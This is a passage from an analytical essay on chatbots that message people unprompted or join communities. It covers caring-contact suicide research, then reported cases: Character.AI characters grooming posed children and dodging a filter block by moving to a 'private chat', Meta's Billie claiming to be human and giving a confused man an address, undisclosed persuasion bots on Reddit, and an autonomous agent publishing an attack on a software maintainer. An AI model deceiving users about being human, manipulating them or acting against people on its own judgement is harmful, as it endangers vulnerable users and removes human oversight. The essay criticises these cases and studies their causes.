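Unprompted messages may also save lives. Health services have long sent "caring contacts" to people who have been suicidal, first as typed letters and later as postcards, emails and texts. *Text2whaiora after a suicide attempt*, a New Zealand paper on designing such texts, describes caring contacts as short, personalised messages that express interest in a person's wellbeing and do not require a reply or any other action.

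People remain at high risk in the weeks after they leave hospital, and many lose touch with care. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents* cites research in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment after discharge. A service that waits for these teenagers to ask for help may not reach them.

*One Size Does Not Fit All*, a review of treatments for suicidal people, describes the best-known trial, which began with psychiatrist Jerome Motto's idea of writing to former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment. Over five years, fewer of those who received the letters died by suicide than of those who did not. The review also describes a more recent trial of text messages for suicidal military personnel. Over 12 months, those who got the texts were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts and made fewer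 suicide attempts than those who received only the usual care, though not every measure improved.

The evidence is mixed overall. A larger review of published trials found caring contacts generally effective in reducing suicidal behaviour, but called for more rigorous studies. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* finds some evidence of fewer self-reported attempts over a year, but conflicting results on deaths and on hospital visits for self-harm. Suicide is rare even in high-risk groups, so a trial needs a great many participants to detect a difference in deaths. The results are still promising for such a cheap measure.

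How these messages work is also uncertain. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*, a plan for a trial with 510 veterans and serving personnel, proposes that the texts might make people feel that they matter, feel connected or responsible to others, or feel less trapped.

### When a commercial bot is the sender

Software can automate caring contacts as well as chatbot messages. *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* explains that software can schedule texts in advance, send them and record their delivery. But the trials of caring contacts tested messages from health services and research teams, and a commercial bot would differ from those senders in several ways that could affect the result.

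A wellbeing check-in would probably choose different people. Motto wrote to patients who had turned away from treatment, whereas Omni's rule allowed messages only to people who were already active, with at least five messages in 14 days. Someone who becomes depressed may stop writing to everyone, including the bot, and would then fall below that threshold. Such a rule makes sense for limiting re-engagement messages, but in a wellbeing check-in it would exclude some of the people who most need one.

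The timing would differ as well. *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth* sets out a schedule of 28 to 30 texts over a year. Participants get one a day for three days, then six weekly, six fortnightly and six monthly texts, with extra ones for occasions such as birthdays, holidays and the anniversary of a loss. Unlike messages from a bot that stops when ignored and continues when answered, these texts follow the same schedule whether or not the participant replies.

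Caring contacts also require very little of the recipient. The sample message from Project Omni contains a question, an offer and an invitation to reply, which may feel like one more thing to deal with for someone who is barely coping. Some clinical messages do seek a response. The French SIAM trial aimed to help people reach support services after leaving hospital, so responding would lead them towards care, whereas responding to a re-engagement message leads them back to the chatbot.

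An operator could copy much of the clinical design by sending a fixed series of messages that tapers off, asking no questions and not counting replies as a measure of success. Whether this would help is unknown. If caring contacts work because a person at a clinic remembered the patient, a generated message may do little for someone who knows a bot wrote it. But some users do feel remembered by companion bots, and for a person whom no clinic is following up, the alternative may be no message at all. Finding out would require a trial that compared a bot's messages with a clinic's messages and with no messages, and that measured self-harm rather than replies.

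The sender must also be ready for an answer. The texts to American Indian youth don't include a request for a response, but the platform that sends them allows individual replies to be typed and stored. When a person in crisis answers a commercial bot's "How are you today?", the model normally writes the next message.

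## Private messages between a bot and a person in distress

When a person in crisis answers a bot, the conversation usually continues in private. That makes it easier for them to say what is wrong, but nobody else is there to notice if the bot answers badly.

### Who is missing from a private conversation

If the woman who stopped her medication had mentioned it in a family group chat, her sister might have remembered what happened the last time she stopped. If she had posted on a health forum and someone had congratulated her, another member could have objected where she would see it. A moderator who noticed three long posts at four in the morning might have written to ask how she was. A bot with long-term memory can supply a little of what the sister knows, but it can't judge its own replies as an outsider could.

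In 2025, two advocacy groups had adults pose as children on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. Their tests give some idea of what can happen when nobody else sees the conversation. One tester, posing as 13-year-old "Emma", told a character called Lesbian Hotline that she was struggling with her attraction to girls. According to ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the character told her that she could change her orientation and suggested going on a date with someone of the opposite gender. When she mentioned a conversion therapy camp, it said there was nothing wrong with such camps. On a forum for gay teenagers, another user would probably have contradicted the character within minutes.

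Software can do part of a moderator's work. When Emma tried to tell an Eeyore character that she was hurting herself, Character.AI blocked the message and offered a helpline. She then said the same thing in common internet slang, which a therapist or another teenager might have known, and the character replied that it sounded nice.

Human therapists also talk to children in private, but ParentsTogether Action points out that many American professionals who work with children must report abuse, and that therapists have set procedures for a child who mentions suicide. Emma told an "Autism Therapist" character that she had lied to her parents so she could visit the flat of a man she had met online. The character answered "I like the way you think!" and advised her on what to wear.

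Parents may not know that such conversations exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a mother, H, whose daughter had begun crying at night and having panic attacks, and had once said that she didn't want to exist. In August 2024, H had never heard of Character.AI. About a month later, she searched the girl's phone one night and noticed several emails from the company. The timing does not show whether the chatbot caused the girl's distress, but H had been looking for an explanation without knowing that the chats existed.

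### What people can say in private

Privacy also helps some of the people it puts at risk. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), quotes Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher who now works on guidelines for children's chatbots. Lee sees nothing inherently wrong with adults or children using a bot to get advice without judgement or to rant about a bad day. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa's critical blog post about chatbots, also defends teenagers' privacy. A teenager with a question about their body may be most embarrassed in front of the parent who would have to approve it.

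The teenagers on Reddit who tried out pronouns with a bot, or described panic through a fictional scene, were using this freedom. It may matter even more to someone who would suffer for speaking openly, such as a gay teenager in a hostile home. For them, the alternative to the bot may be telling nobody, rather than telling a supportive group of friends.

These are reasons to expect a benefit, not measurements of one. Telling a bot about their distress could be practice for telling a doctor, or it could bring the person just enough relief to put off the appointment. Which happens probably depends a good deal on how the bot replies.

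### Iris Winter, a tarot reader on Instagram

People also confide in bots not designed for it. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes how Luke Whiting and his business partner, Max Ockner, were looking for a business idea in autumn 2024 and decided to create AI personas on Instagram. They built the personas on Anthropic's model Claude, using its API, which lets other software send text to the model and receive its replies. The personas included a maths tutor, a parenting expert, a financial adviser and a life coach.

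Anyone could start chatting with these accounts for free in Instagram's direct messages. After a certain number of messages, the bot sent a link to the payment service Stripe and asked for a few dollars to continue. The first personas attracted little interest, but a tarot reader named Iris Winter did better.

The founders had meant the bot to entertain people, but as thousands of messages came in, they noticed that a significant number of users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others expressed thoughts of self-harm. A small group chatted with the bot incessantly and may have become dependent on it.

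People often want a tarot reading because they are worried about money or a relationship, and this bot required no appointment and was free at first. An operator might therefore find more distress in messages to a fortune-teller bot than in messages to a maths tutor bot, even if both use the same model.

The founders' limit on free messages was a poor fit for these users. Such limits are a common and fairly honest way to sell software, since people can try it before they pay, but the people who write most reach the limit first, and some of them write a lot because they are desperate. If Iris Winter charged as the other personas did, someone explaining that they were about to lose their home could have received a payment link halfway through, without anyone intending it.

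Whiting and Ockner eventually shut the bot down because of what they had seen. This was easier for them than it would be for a large company, because their project was small and they had little revenue to lose. People who had confided in Iris Winter could no longer do so, but two people running a tarot account were not equipped to look after users at risk of homelessness or self-harm.

Platformer gives no count of the users in distress, and the case can't show whether the bot made anyone worse. The founders learned of the suffering because the people running the bot could see the messages. No one else could, including the users' friends and relatives.

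### Big sis Billie and Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he messaged friends in Thailand late at night.

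Those messages included a chat with Big sis Billie, a character Meta had created itself. Meta introduced the original Billie in 2023, using the likeness of the television star Kendall Jenner. It dropped that version in less than a year but kept a variant with a different face on Facebook Messenger.

Bue wrote first. Horwitz reports that Bue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and that nobody knows how he came across the character. Billie had a standard opening line, "Hey! I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante", but nothing in the record shows that it contacted Bue before he opened the chat.

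The full transcript is only about a thousand words long. In often garbled messages, Bue told the bot, Billie, that he had had a stroke and was confused. He called Billie his sister and invited her to visit him in the United States. The bot asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. Bue never asked for romance, but when he wrote that he wouldn't die before meeting her, the bot replied that its feelings went beyond sisterly love.

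Bue replied that they should wait and see, and meet first. He had raised the idea of a visit, but the bot proposed the date, offering to come to New Jersey that weekend. When he suggested that he visit instead, the bot gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

He repeatedly asked whether she was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the bot answered.

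Meta put a warning at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" stayed in small type under Billie's name, and beside the name was a blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. A healthy adult might have worked out what this combination meant, but it was a lot to ask of a man awaiting a dementia screening.

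On 25 March 2025, Bue packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York and wouldn't tell Linda who it was. She suspected someone wanted to rob him. She had their daughter, Julie, talk to him on the phone, took him on an errand to distract him and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. According to the family, the police could only persuade Bue to carry a tracking device. That evening he hurried off towards the station in the dark and fell near a university car park, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

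The family knew his history and did nearly everything relatives could do, but they knew nothing about the friend they were arguing against. They opened his Messenger account only the next day, and Julie recognised at once that Billie was an AI. If she had seen the chat that morning, she could at least have told him so, though he might not have believed her.

The transcript is strong evidence of what the bot wrote. The bot's invitation explains why Bue left home, but it didn't make his fall inevitable. The account of that day comes mainly from his family, who chose to publicise the case.

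### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta had a rulebook of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, for the staff and contractors who trained its chatbots. Horwitz found no restriction in it on bots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, as Billie did with Bue. The rulebook also permitted bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to give inaccurate information.

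After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. A spokesman said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta was revising the standards. As of August 2025, Meta had not changed the provisions that let bots give false information or engage in romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why it let bots claim to be real people.

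The change for children would not have helped Bue. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter tested Billie and other Meta personas. They still flirted, often suggested meeting in person without prompting, and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

### A bot that asked a "12-year-old" for a private chat

In a 2025 test by ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, a Character.AI character named Kai wrote "no one can see us" to an adult posing as a 12-year-old girl. The line drew attention in late 2026, during Character.AI's bankruptcy, and Brinsa reports that it appears in a public filing in the case. The test summary quotes other lines from the exchange.

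"Olivia" was an invented girl whose account gave her age as 13 because Character.AI did not accept younger users. She told the character Kai that she was 12, and Kai gave its age as 21. Kai dismissed the age difference and steered the story towards sex, until Character.AI's filter blocked one of its messages. Kai then asked Olivia to move to a "private chat" and explained how to do this in the browser. When she hesitated, it told her that the new chat would be "exactly the same, but it's private", although their existing chat was already private. After she left, the app sent her a notification to bring her back.

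ParentsTogether Action compares a chatbot's request for privacy to how sexual predators persuade a child to move from a public site to a more secluded one, and asks whether Character.AI trained its model on predatory conversations. That is possible, but a simpler explanation may be that a request for privacy is a plausible next line in a story about a hidden encounter. A child reading it would face the same pressure in either case.

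The test was designed to find out what the bots would do, so it doesn't measure how often they do it. The team made accounts for five invented children and picked 50 characters, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They chatted with each character for 15 minutes, then had longer conversations with the 26 that had offered ideas and asked questions. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation.

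That total is hard to interpret because the categories were broad. Excessive praise counted as grooming, for instance. The testers also brought up sensitive subjects in some chats, and in this one Olivia told Kai she was ready to take things further. But Kai, as an adult character, should have refused a child who wrote that, and did not.

Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. The company called its measures "extraordinary steps", as quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children can still get around the age limit by entering a false birthdate. The limit also does not cover adults such as Bue.

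### Secrecy, claims to be human, and requests for money or meetings

Kai asked for secrecy, Billie claimed to be human, and both Billie and the founders' Instagram bots asked for something outside the conversation. A bot can have one of these problems without the others.

When a user keeps conversations with a bot secret, people who might correct the bot don't see what it says. In the ParentsTogether Action test, a character based on Rey from *Star Wars* encouraged Emma to stop taking her antidepressants and helped her hide this from her parents. Another character, Your Homework Helper, accepted a 14-year-old's suggestion to pose as a school friend when it texted at dinner time. The harm depends on what is hidden. A secret crush on a fictional character may not hurt a teenager, but a parent needs to know if a child with depression has stopped taking her medication.

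Bots have also promised confidentiality that they cannot provide. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained that therapist characters claimed to keep everything confidential, although the operators' terms let them use the chats for product development or marketing. One of these characters, on Character.AI, also claimed to have worked in therapy since 1999. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes another test, in which a therapist character promised that what the user shared would stay "just between you and me". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a character called itself a "safe, confidential space" when someone asked whether the chat was private.

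Kai's assurance was false in the same way, because Character.AI's software was checking the messages while Kai asked for more privacy. The company also stored chats with users' profiles and gave flagged users risk scores, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). A user who believes such a promise may reveal more to the company without their family knowing anything.

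A bot's claim to be human affects how the user understands everything else it says. Because Bue believed Billie was a real person, he took the address as a place he could go rather than a detail in a story. Julie thinks he would probably have been deterred if the bot hadn't told him it was real.

Characters on Character.AI also claimed to be human. A dermatologist character gave medical advice to a supposed 13-year-old, then said it was a real human. When a 15-year-old told a character based on the footballer Patrick Mahomes that his mother thought it was an AI, the character replied that she "must be losing her mind". A written notice that a character is an AI stays the same, while the character can reassure the user each time they have doubts, and can turn a child against a parent who is telling the truth.

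Some Character.AI users evidently thought that a real person had started typing or was watching their chat. The company told them on a help page that "Characters are good at pretending to be real." The Kentucky Attorney General quotes this line as marketing, but a help page is a weak example of advertising. The page is good evidence that the confusion was common enough for the company to address it.

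The Instagram bots' request for money could affect even someone who knew they were talking to a program. A person in distress may pay because they can't bear to stop talking to it. To judge whether such a request is fair, an operator would need to consider the user's situation as well as the price.

An invitation to meet is different because a chatbot can never show up. It can be harmless if the user knows the story is fiction. In the ParentsTogether Action test, a *Spider-Man* character invited a 14-year-old to a film night and agreed to send an address, much as a character in a game might. The same offer becomes dangerous if the user thinks someone is waiting, and Bue had asked about that before he packed his suitcase.

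## Bots that post in communities

In a community, other members can correct a bot's mistakes, which they can't do in a private chat. But an audience makes some mistakes worse, because the bot can expose a person in front of everyone they know there.

A personal bot mainly reads what its user types to it. A community bot also reads messages that people write to each other, including messages from people who joined long before the bot did and have never addressed it. It may keep notes on hundreds of members in one store. A note such as "User stopped taking their medication" doesn't show when that happened, and in a community bot's memory it may also fail to show which member it is about. The bot might then ask the wrong person about their medication in front of the others.

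Communities still have good reasons to want bots. *Adopting Third-party Bots for Managing Online Communities* (Hwang, Kiene and colleagues, 2024) describes bots that greet newcomers, catch spam and hateful posts, and run small games. It also cites research suggesting that a bot is sometimes a better way to raise a taboo subject. But it notes that automated tools on Wikipedia have penalised newcomers disproportionately and discouraged them from staying.

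### Which channels a bot can read, and when it posts

Discord divides each community, or server, into channels on separate topics. Volunteers run most servers and choose which bots to add. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former server leaders between January and July 2022. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and a typical bot followed fixed rules. They cite an estimate that more than 30% of servers already used bots.

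A bot connects to Discord through an interface for outside software. Whenever someone posts in a channel the bot can view, Discord sends the bot a copy over a connection called the gateway. Viewing a channel and posting in it are separate permissions, so an administrator can let a bot read ten channels and post in only one. Members notice where a bot posts and may assume it reads only those channels.

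An operator can also restrict a bot through its instructions, for example by telling the model not to mention other channels. This is weaker than using permissions to stop Discord from sending the bot messages from those channels, because a model that has received a message can repeat it despite the instruction.

The simplest bots post only when a member types the bot's name or a command. Others pass every new message to a model, which either writes a reply or returns nothing, and some also post on a timer. A reply to someone who was talking to other members is an unprompted message. A bot that chooses when to post must read far more than one that waits for its name, because the model has to read a conversation to judge whether it needs a reply.

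A member of a gaming channel might write "can't do this any more" at two in the morning. A bot that replies only when it is named will stay silent, even if the member is suicidal and nobody else is awake. If the bot instead decides which messages to answer, it might post a helpline number in front of 300 people when the member was complaining about a difficult level. The second mistake is less serious, but the embarrassment may make the member more guarded next time.

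### A Claude bot in a Discord server for gay gamers

Members of a Discord server for gay gamers voted to confine a bot built on Anthropic's model Claude to its own channel, but a moderator overrode them, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee*. The moderator, Jason Clinton, was also Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

The most detailed timeline comes from *Anthropic and Allegations of Cult-Like Behavior*, which relays reporting by the news site Cybernews and looks AI-generated, so its details need some caution. By this account, Clinton helped found the server in 2020, and an early version of the bot, called Clawd, arrived in January 2025. By March, members were worried about privacy and about how the bot was changing the server. After the vote, on 27 November, Clinton restored the bot with access to several channels.

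The vote may have been flawed. 3L3C's *When AI Hurts Community*, a marketing blog's retelling that names no sources, reports that the poll asked how to integrate the bot but gave no option to reject it. If so, even the result that Clinton set aside understated the opposition to the bot.

The bot could apparently read more than members had agreed to. In early December it wrote, "I do have gateway access to see messages come through." This is weak evidence, because chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. But 3L3C also describes the bot referring to conversations in other channels, including one about a member playing the game *Final Fantasy VII Rebirth*. If that is accurate, the bot had received those messages, and any limit on it applied only to where it posted. The remark about the game does not show whether the bot had saved a lasting note about the member or had the message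 in its context window.

Members objected to one person making the decision, and to a bot taking part in a place they valued for human company. One is quoted as saying, "The whole point was to connect with each other, not talk to Claude." Many members worked in technology, and 3L3C does not portray them as opposed to AI in general. Privacy also mattered more on this server than on most gaming servers, because a member who had not come out at home might write things there that he wrote nowhere else.

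Clinton reportedly answered the complaint about the vote by saying that "the mob doesn't get to rule". On privacy, members were told that Discord already ran their messages through a language model for safety, as its privacy policy disclosed. That may well be true, but unlike a safety filter, a chatbot can join a conversation and bring up what someone wrote in another channel.

Clinton also defended the bot for its own sake, telling members, "We're bringing a new kind of sentience into existence." sambowne (2025), in *Infosec Decoded Season 5 #99*, quotes a longer passage in which he added that models "experience something like anxiety and fear". He compared their moral status to a goldfish's. At the time, Anthropic considered it highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status. Even if Clinton was right, members' discomfort was a reason to keep the bot in its own channel, and the interests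 of a bot with a goldfish's moral status would hardly outweigh that discomfort.

Members told 404 Media that the once lively server had become a "ghost town", and they blamed both the bot and Clinton's behaviour after its launch. These members spoke anonymously, and people angry enough to talk to a reporter may exaggerate. It is also hard to tell how many members would have stayed if they had agreed to the bot beforehand.

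### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, according to Willison in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Unlike members of the Discord server, who knew which account was the bot, the forum's members did not know which accounts were posting AI-generated comments. The forum had about 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025).

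The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments, by The Decoder's count. A delta is a symbol that the person who started a discussion awards to a comment that changed or seriously challenged their view. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, the main finding was that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones.

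Some of that advantage may have come from lying. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. When someone changes their mind after reading a survivor's story, they may be trusting the experience more than the argument. The bots could invent a life story to suit the discussion, which human commenters who told the truth could not do.

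Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* explains that the team also used a separate bot to scan the Reddit profiles of the people it was trying to persuade, so that it could tailor replies to them. The system inferred each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts. The posts were public, but someone who mentioned a divorce on one forum and a home town on another had not put those details together for a stranger to use in an argument.

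Moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them about it, and the moderators then told the forum. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and said it had issued formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers later decided not to publish.

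The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They have a point that people may respond differently when they know they are arguing with a bot, and that a propagandist would not ask permission. But there were other ways to study the question. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum by showing the answers to paid evaluators instead of posting them. That method is less realistic, but it doesn't deceive people who came to the forum for a sincere discussion.

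Unlike with most community bots, researchers reviewed these bots' comments before posting them, to keep out anything harmful or unethical. They still let through a comment in which a bot posed as a male rape victim and played down his trauma. A real survivor who read it could have taken it as evidence that other men cope better. The deltas recorded whether the person who started the discussion had changed their mind, so they could not show whether a comment had hurt a reader who did not reply.

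### An agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The person who ran the agent said no human had reviewed the attack before it was published. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that an account for the agent, named MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

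Shambaugh rejected the contribution because Matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code contributions, and he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that preparing the task took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through its own accounts and work between conversations. Its operator, who came forward anonymously, had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own timers for checking mentions and answering comments, and blog often about its work. The operator wanted the blog to replace messages from the agent, and therefore supervised it mainly by reading what it had already published. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually replied, "you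 respond, dont ask me".

The agent got its personality from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and not to let anyone intimidate it. None of the instructions were to attack people. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh found it most remarkable that the file looked so ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks that people usually need to make a model misbehave.

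It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The evidence for autonomy is that the code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, and that the agent produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator is anonymous, and the only logs available are the agent's public actions on GitHub. The operator could have invented both the story and the personality file.

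The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. By their own account, when it reported criticism, they only told it to act more professionally.

Shambaugh estimates, from his own impression, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his account or the full discussion. Other software added to the damage when the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that, it later admitted, AI had fabricated. Shambaugh expects that a person who found the attack would probably ask him about it or check GitHub, but he wonders what another agent would do (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026).

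A moderator can delete a bot's post from a forum and ban its account. Shambaugh could close the request, but he had no control over the agent's own website. He did have a blog where he could respond and the skill to examine the evidence. A depressed 17-year-old who moderates a fan forum could face the same kind of post without a blog or that skill.

### When a bot alludes to something said in private

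The only privacy rule in MJ Rathbun's personality file was not to leak anything private. The file did not define "private", and simply dividing information into public and secret would not have helped much. The people profiled on r/changemyview had posted in public, and every member of the gay gamers' server could see the messages there, yet people in both places had reason to object to how a bot used what they had written.

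The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered a better test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Contextual integrity is the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about a drinking problem, but not to tell the patient's employer. To apply the test, one asks who passes the information on, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms the person shared it. A change in any of these can break the norm even if the information stays the same.

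In a hypothetical case, a member named Dan tells a community bot in a direct message that his boyfriend has left him, that he has been drinking every night, and that he hasn't told anyone. His brother is also on the server and doesn't know that Dan is gay. Two days later, someone in a public channel asks who is free to play on Friday. The bot posts, "Go easy on Dan this week, he's having a rough time."

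| | Dan's private message | The bot's public post |
|---|---|---|
| Who passes it on | Dan | The bot |
| Who receives it | The bot, and whoever can read its logs | Everyone in the channel, including Dan's brother |
| Whom it is about | Dan and his ex-boyfriend | Dan |
| What it contains | A breakup and heavy drinking | A hint that something is wrong |
| On what terms | In confidence, to get some support | None that Dan agreed to |

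The post is kind and contains none of the facts Dan confided, so a filter for words such as "boyfriend" or "drinking" would let it through. But the hint is enough for his brother to ask what has happened, and Dan must then either lie or come out to him before he is ready. The bot could have used the same note properly by asking Dan in private whether he wanted a quiet week.

Serious danger changes where a bot can appropriately send personal information. If Dan had written that he planned to kill himself that night, the bot could be justified in alerting someone trained to help, even without his agreement, but not in posting about it in the gaming channel.

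The leak has a simple technical cause. The bot keeps notes from private and public conversations in one store, and the software that retrieves them doesn't check who will read the reply. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) calls this problem cross-audience memory leakage. As with channel permissions, keeping the note out of the prompt is safer than telling the model to be discreet, because an instruction has to work every time. If a bot has a probability p of revealing a given secret in each post, and the posts are independent, the chance that it has done so at least once after n posts is

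1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5% and 200 posts, that comes to about 63%. A busy bot could write 200 posts in a week.

### How well models judge what to share

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues tested this judgement in *CIMemories* (2025). They invented user profiles with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave them to models as memories. The models then carried out tasks for the user that involved other people or institutions. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, gives examples such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each pair of attribute and task has a label for whether sharing the attribute would be appropriate. For instance, medical history is inappropriate in a loan application but could be essential in a letter to a doctor.

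The worst of the leading models had a violation rate of 69%, counted by attribute. GPT-5 did far better, but its violations accumulated. It had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different attributes on different runs, so a test that runs each prompt only once would miss many of the leaks.

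Models with fewer violations often did the tasks less well because they also withheld information the recipient needed. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve this. They tended to make models share everything or nothing, even though what they should have shared depended on the recipient.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) rejected the dataset for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only when read together. One profile, for example, introduces its user by name and later refers to him only as "he". Much of the released data also lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. In the tasks, an assistant writes on behalf of one person, so they don't measure how a bot behaves in a group, where the person the information is about may also be reading.

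GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may judge better, though progress on other skills doesn't guarantee it. *Privacy Collapse* found that further training for a harmless purpose, such as making a model more helpful, could weaken its ability to tell necessary uses of memory from inappropriate ones. In one of its examples, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An operator who trains a community bot to be warmer and more forthcoming could unintentionally cause the same problem.

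A bot might also reveal something that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents a benchmark for latent risks of this kind, which arise across separate sessions. A community member might mention a weekly Thursday appointment in one channel, nausea in another and a wig in a third. Few people read all three channels closely, but a bot that does could infer that she is having chemotherapy and wish her luck with it.

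### Whether a vote can consent for everyone

A vote is a fair way to settle shared matters. If most members want a bot that posts jokes in the main channel, the rest can reasonably be expected to put up with the jokes. Reading access is different because most members lose little if a bot reads three years of old messages, but someone who once wrote there about self-harm could lose a great deal. They wrote for the people in the channel at the time, and a later majority can't consent on their behalf to software keeping notes on it.

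The members with the most to fear from a bot may also be the least able to argue against it. A woman hiding from a violent former partner has good reason to object to a bot that remembers where members live. To persuade the others, she might have to explain why in a channel that the bot can read. A secret ballot would let her vote safely, but the majority still wouldn't know what was at stake. Some vulnerable members will also miss the vote because they are ill or joined later.

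A serious objection to giving every member a veto is that one person could block a bot that many others find useful, and some of those others may be vulnerable too. A member with a brain injury, for example, might rely on the bot's summaries to follow a fast conversation. It seems fairest to let the majority decide where a bot may post, and to let each member decide whether it may read or keep their messages. This is awkward in practice because a summary that leaves out one person's messages may be misleading. Separate channels with and without the bot are cruder but much easier to run.

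The problem was different on the gay gamers' server, where most members had chosen the more cautious arrangement and one moderator gave the bot more access. Moderators should sometimes overrule a vote, for instance if most members want to drive someone out. But overruling a vote is much easier to defend when it protects people who would otherwise be harmed than when it gives a bot more access to them.

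Platforms sometimes add a bot before members can vote on it. In *Regarding the current reveal of Discord pushing their AI Bot onto servers*, a user of Discord's support forum objected to reports that the company was adding its own AI bot, Clyde, to servers without the owners' consent. The user declared that they did not consent to any bot learning from their messages, but such a statement doesn't change what the software can read.

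A member who objects to a bot can leave the community, but an isolated person who leaves may lose most of their social contact. The alternatives to leaving protect them only partly.

| What a member can do | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block or mute the bot | They no longer have to read its posts | The bot can still read theirs |
| Delete old messages | The bot can't find them on the server later | Notes or copies the bot has already saved |
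| Ask the operator to show and delete its notes | Mistakes and sensitive details may come to light | Whether the operator finds and removes everything |
| Post from a new account | New notes are not attached to the old name | Friends, or the bot, may recognise them |
| Ask for a channel the bot can't view | New messages there don't reach the bot | Another member may repeat them elsewhere |

The separate channel is probably the most useful of these, because it stops the bot from receiving any messages posted there and lets other members keep using the bot elsewhere. It is also fairly easy to check, because the member list beside a Discord channel includes the bots that can view it. A worried member can look there instead of asking the bot.

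## How weeks of contact can deepen a crisis, and what the cases prove

If a chatbot agrees with a user's alarming belief in private, remembers it and brings it up again, the belief could last far longer. Researchers have proposed a mechanism for this, and chat logs and lawsuits describe episodes that resemble it. Establishing that a chatbot caused those episodes is much harder.

### The proposed feedback loop

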